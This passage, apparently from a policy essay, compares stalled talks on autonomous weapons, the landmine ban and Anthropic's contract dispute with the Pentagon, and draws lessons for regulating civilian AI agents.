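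Military advantage underlies the disputes about wording. A remotely controlled drone is useless when the enemy jams its radio link, whereas one that finds its own target can carry on. The US State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States worried that a treaty would deny useful, even life-saving, technology to the countries that obeyed it, and would miss the dangers of military AI outside weapons. The second objection is a good one, because software that recommends targets to a hurried officer may be as dangerous as a drone that picks its own, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. But that is a reason to write a wider treaty. The United States instead offered principles that cover more uses of AI but are not binding.

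Compliance is also hard to verify. Two drones can be identical except that one waits for an operator's command. An inspector would need to see the software, which armies keep secret, and the owner could change it the day after the inspection. A regulator would face the same difficulty in checking for an approval step in a civilian scaffold, though an army has stronger reasons to refuse an inspection.

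Meanwhile, autonomous weapons are coming into use, though people disagree about how widely. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report of weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Tegmark says that such weapons are already killing civilians. But according to Al-Monitor (2026), experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people as of August. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have reached a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, but the evidence is also poor because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. Armies that come to depend on these weapons will have more to lose from a ban.

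### How governments banned landmines

Governments can get around a veto, as they did with landmines. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. Their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they rejected the exceptions that the United States asked for. In Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

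An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to attack. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not those that a soldier sets off by command. Some models work either way, so the same device can be legal or illegal depending on whether a soldier or the victim sets it off. Negotiators therefore drew a line at human control that was clear enough for armies to follow, without first defining control in general.

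The mine ban also came after armies had laid mines for decades, so a weapon already in use can sometimes still be banned. Members then destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. However, many armies had decided that they could manage without mines, and photographs of injured children helped build public support for the ban. Commanders whose drones keep losing their radio links will be less willing to give up autonomy.

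The treaty has also lost members where the threat is greatest. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason. It could still set a common definition, bind perhaps 100 countries and shrink the market for the worst weapons, but at first it would probably not restrain the countries that build the most advanced ones. Supporters can pursue such a treaty alongside two more years of talks in which Russia can block any result, so the case for starting a separate process is strong.

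### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Without a treaty, a developer can try to set a limit by contract. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

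The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which rests on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

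The majority's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who relies on developers to enforce limits. A developer that can withdraw its model or change how it behaves can stop a customer from misusing it. For an army, that power means a private company could disable its equipment during a war. Elected governments can fairly claim that they, not suppliers, should decide how to defend the country. But this government also opposes the binding international rules that would take the decision away from suppliers, so the only external limits left are those that suppliers set. The government has a strong reason to remove those limits and the power to punish a company that insists on them. Another supplier may accept the contract without conditions.

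The dispute shows that a developer's own limits are least dependable when the customer is a government, which can designate a supplier a national security risk. Most customers lack that power, and a firm that dislikes a vendor's terms can only complain or go elsewhere, so the dispute does not show that developers' limits are useless.

### What carries over to civilian agents

Supporters of a limit on civilian agents should avoid any forum in which the party they want to restrain has a veto. In September, Amodei and Altman took their request to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have one. Most decisions about agents don't need a treaty, though. One government can begin alone, because a parliament decides by majority and can apply its rules to every product sold in the country, wherever the developer is based.

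The ICRC's structure also suits AI agents well. A short list of forbidden systems, such as agents that nobody can shut down, can win support from people who would never agree on a definition of full autonomy. The ICRC's limits on all other systems have close civilian equivalents, since a regulator can restrict which accounts an agent may use, how long it may run before somebody checks it, which networks it may reach and how many actions it may take. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to copy, because agents built on language models are often unpredictable in small ways. A regulator would have to forbid only unpredictability that could do serious harm.

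Speed matters more for civilian agents than it did for weapons. If the length of task agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that governments have given themselves to develop an instrument. A rule tied to what agents can do today would be out of date before it took effect. Wording based on human control lasts longer, which is one reason "meaningful human control" has stayed in use through 13 years of talks. But such wording needs a test of whether the control works.

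Some obstacles to a weapons ban are much smaller in civilian life. A firm that obeys a rule can report a rival that breaks it, and a court can fine the rival. A country that gives up a weapon has no such protection from its enemies. Inspectors can also demand a firm's records, people harmed by an agent can sue, and customers and insurers can insist on controls before anything goes wrong. Weapons campaigners have hardly any of these tools, so their failure to get a treaty is weak evidence that domestic rules on agents would fail.

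A campaign against civilian agents faces other, larger obstacles. Few organisations can build a guided missile, but anyone with a laptop can assemble an agent, and no single body oversees medical, financial and household agents. Unlike autonomous weapons, these agents can run dozens of harmless errands a day, so the campaign has to answer objections from millions of satisfied users.

The weapons talks are a better guide to the development of frontier models than to the use of agents in business. Governments treat the most capable models as a source of national power, developers keep their methods secret, and rival countries fear that the other side would cheat. An agreement between the United States and China to slow frontier development would face most of the obstacles that stopped the talks in Geneva. Its one advantage is that it would have to cover only a few companies and very large data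 centres, which are easier to find than code in a drone.
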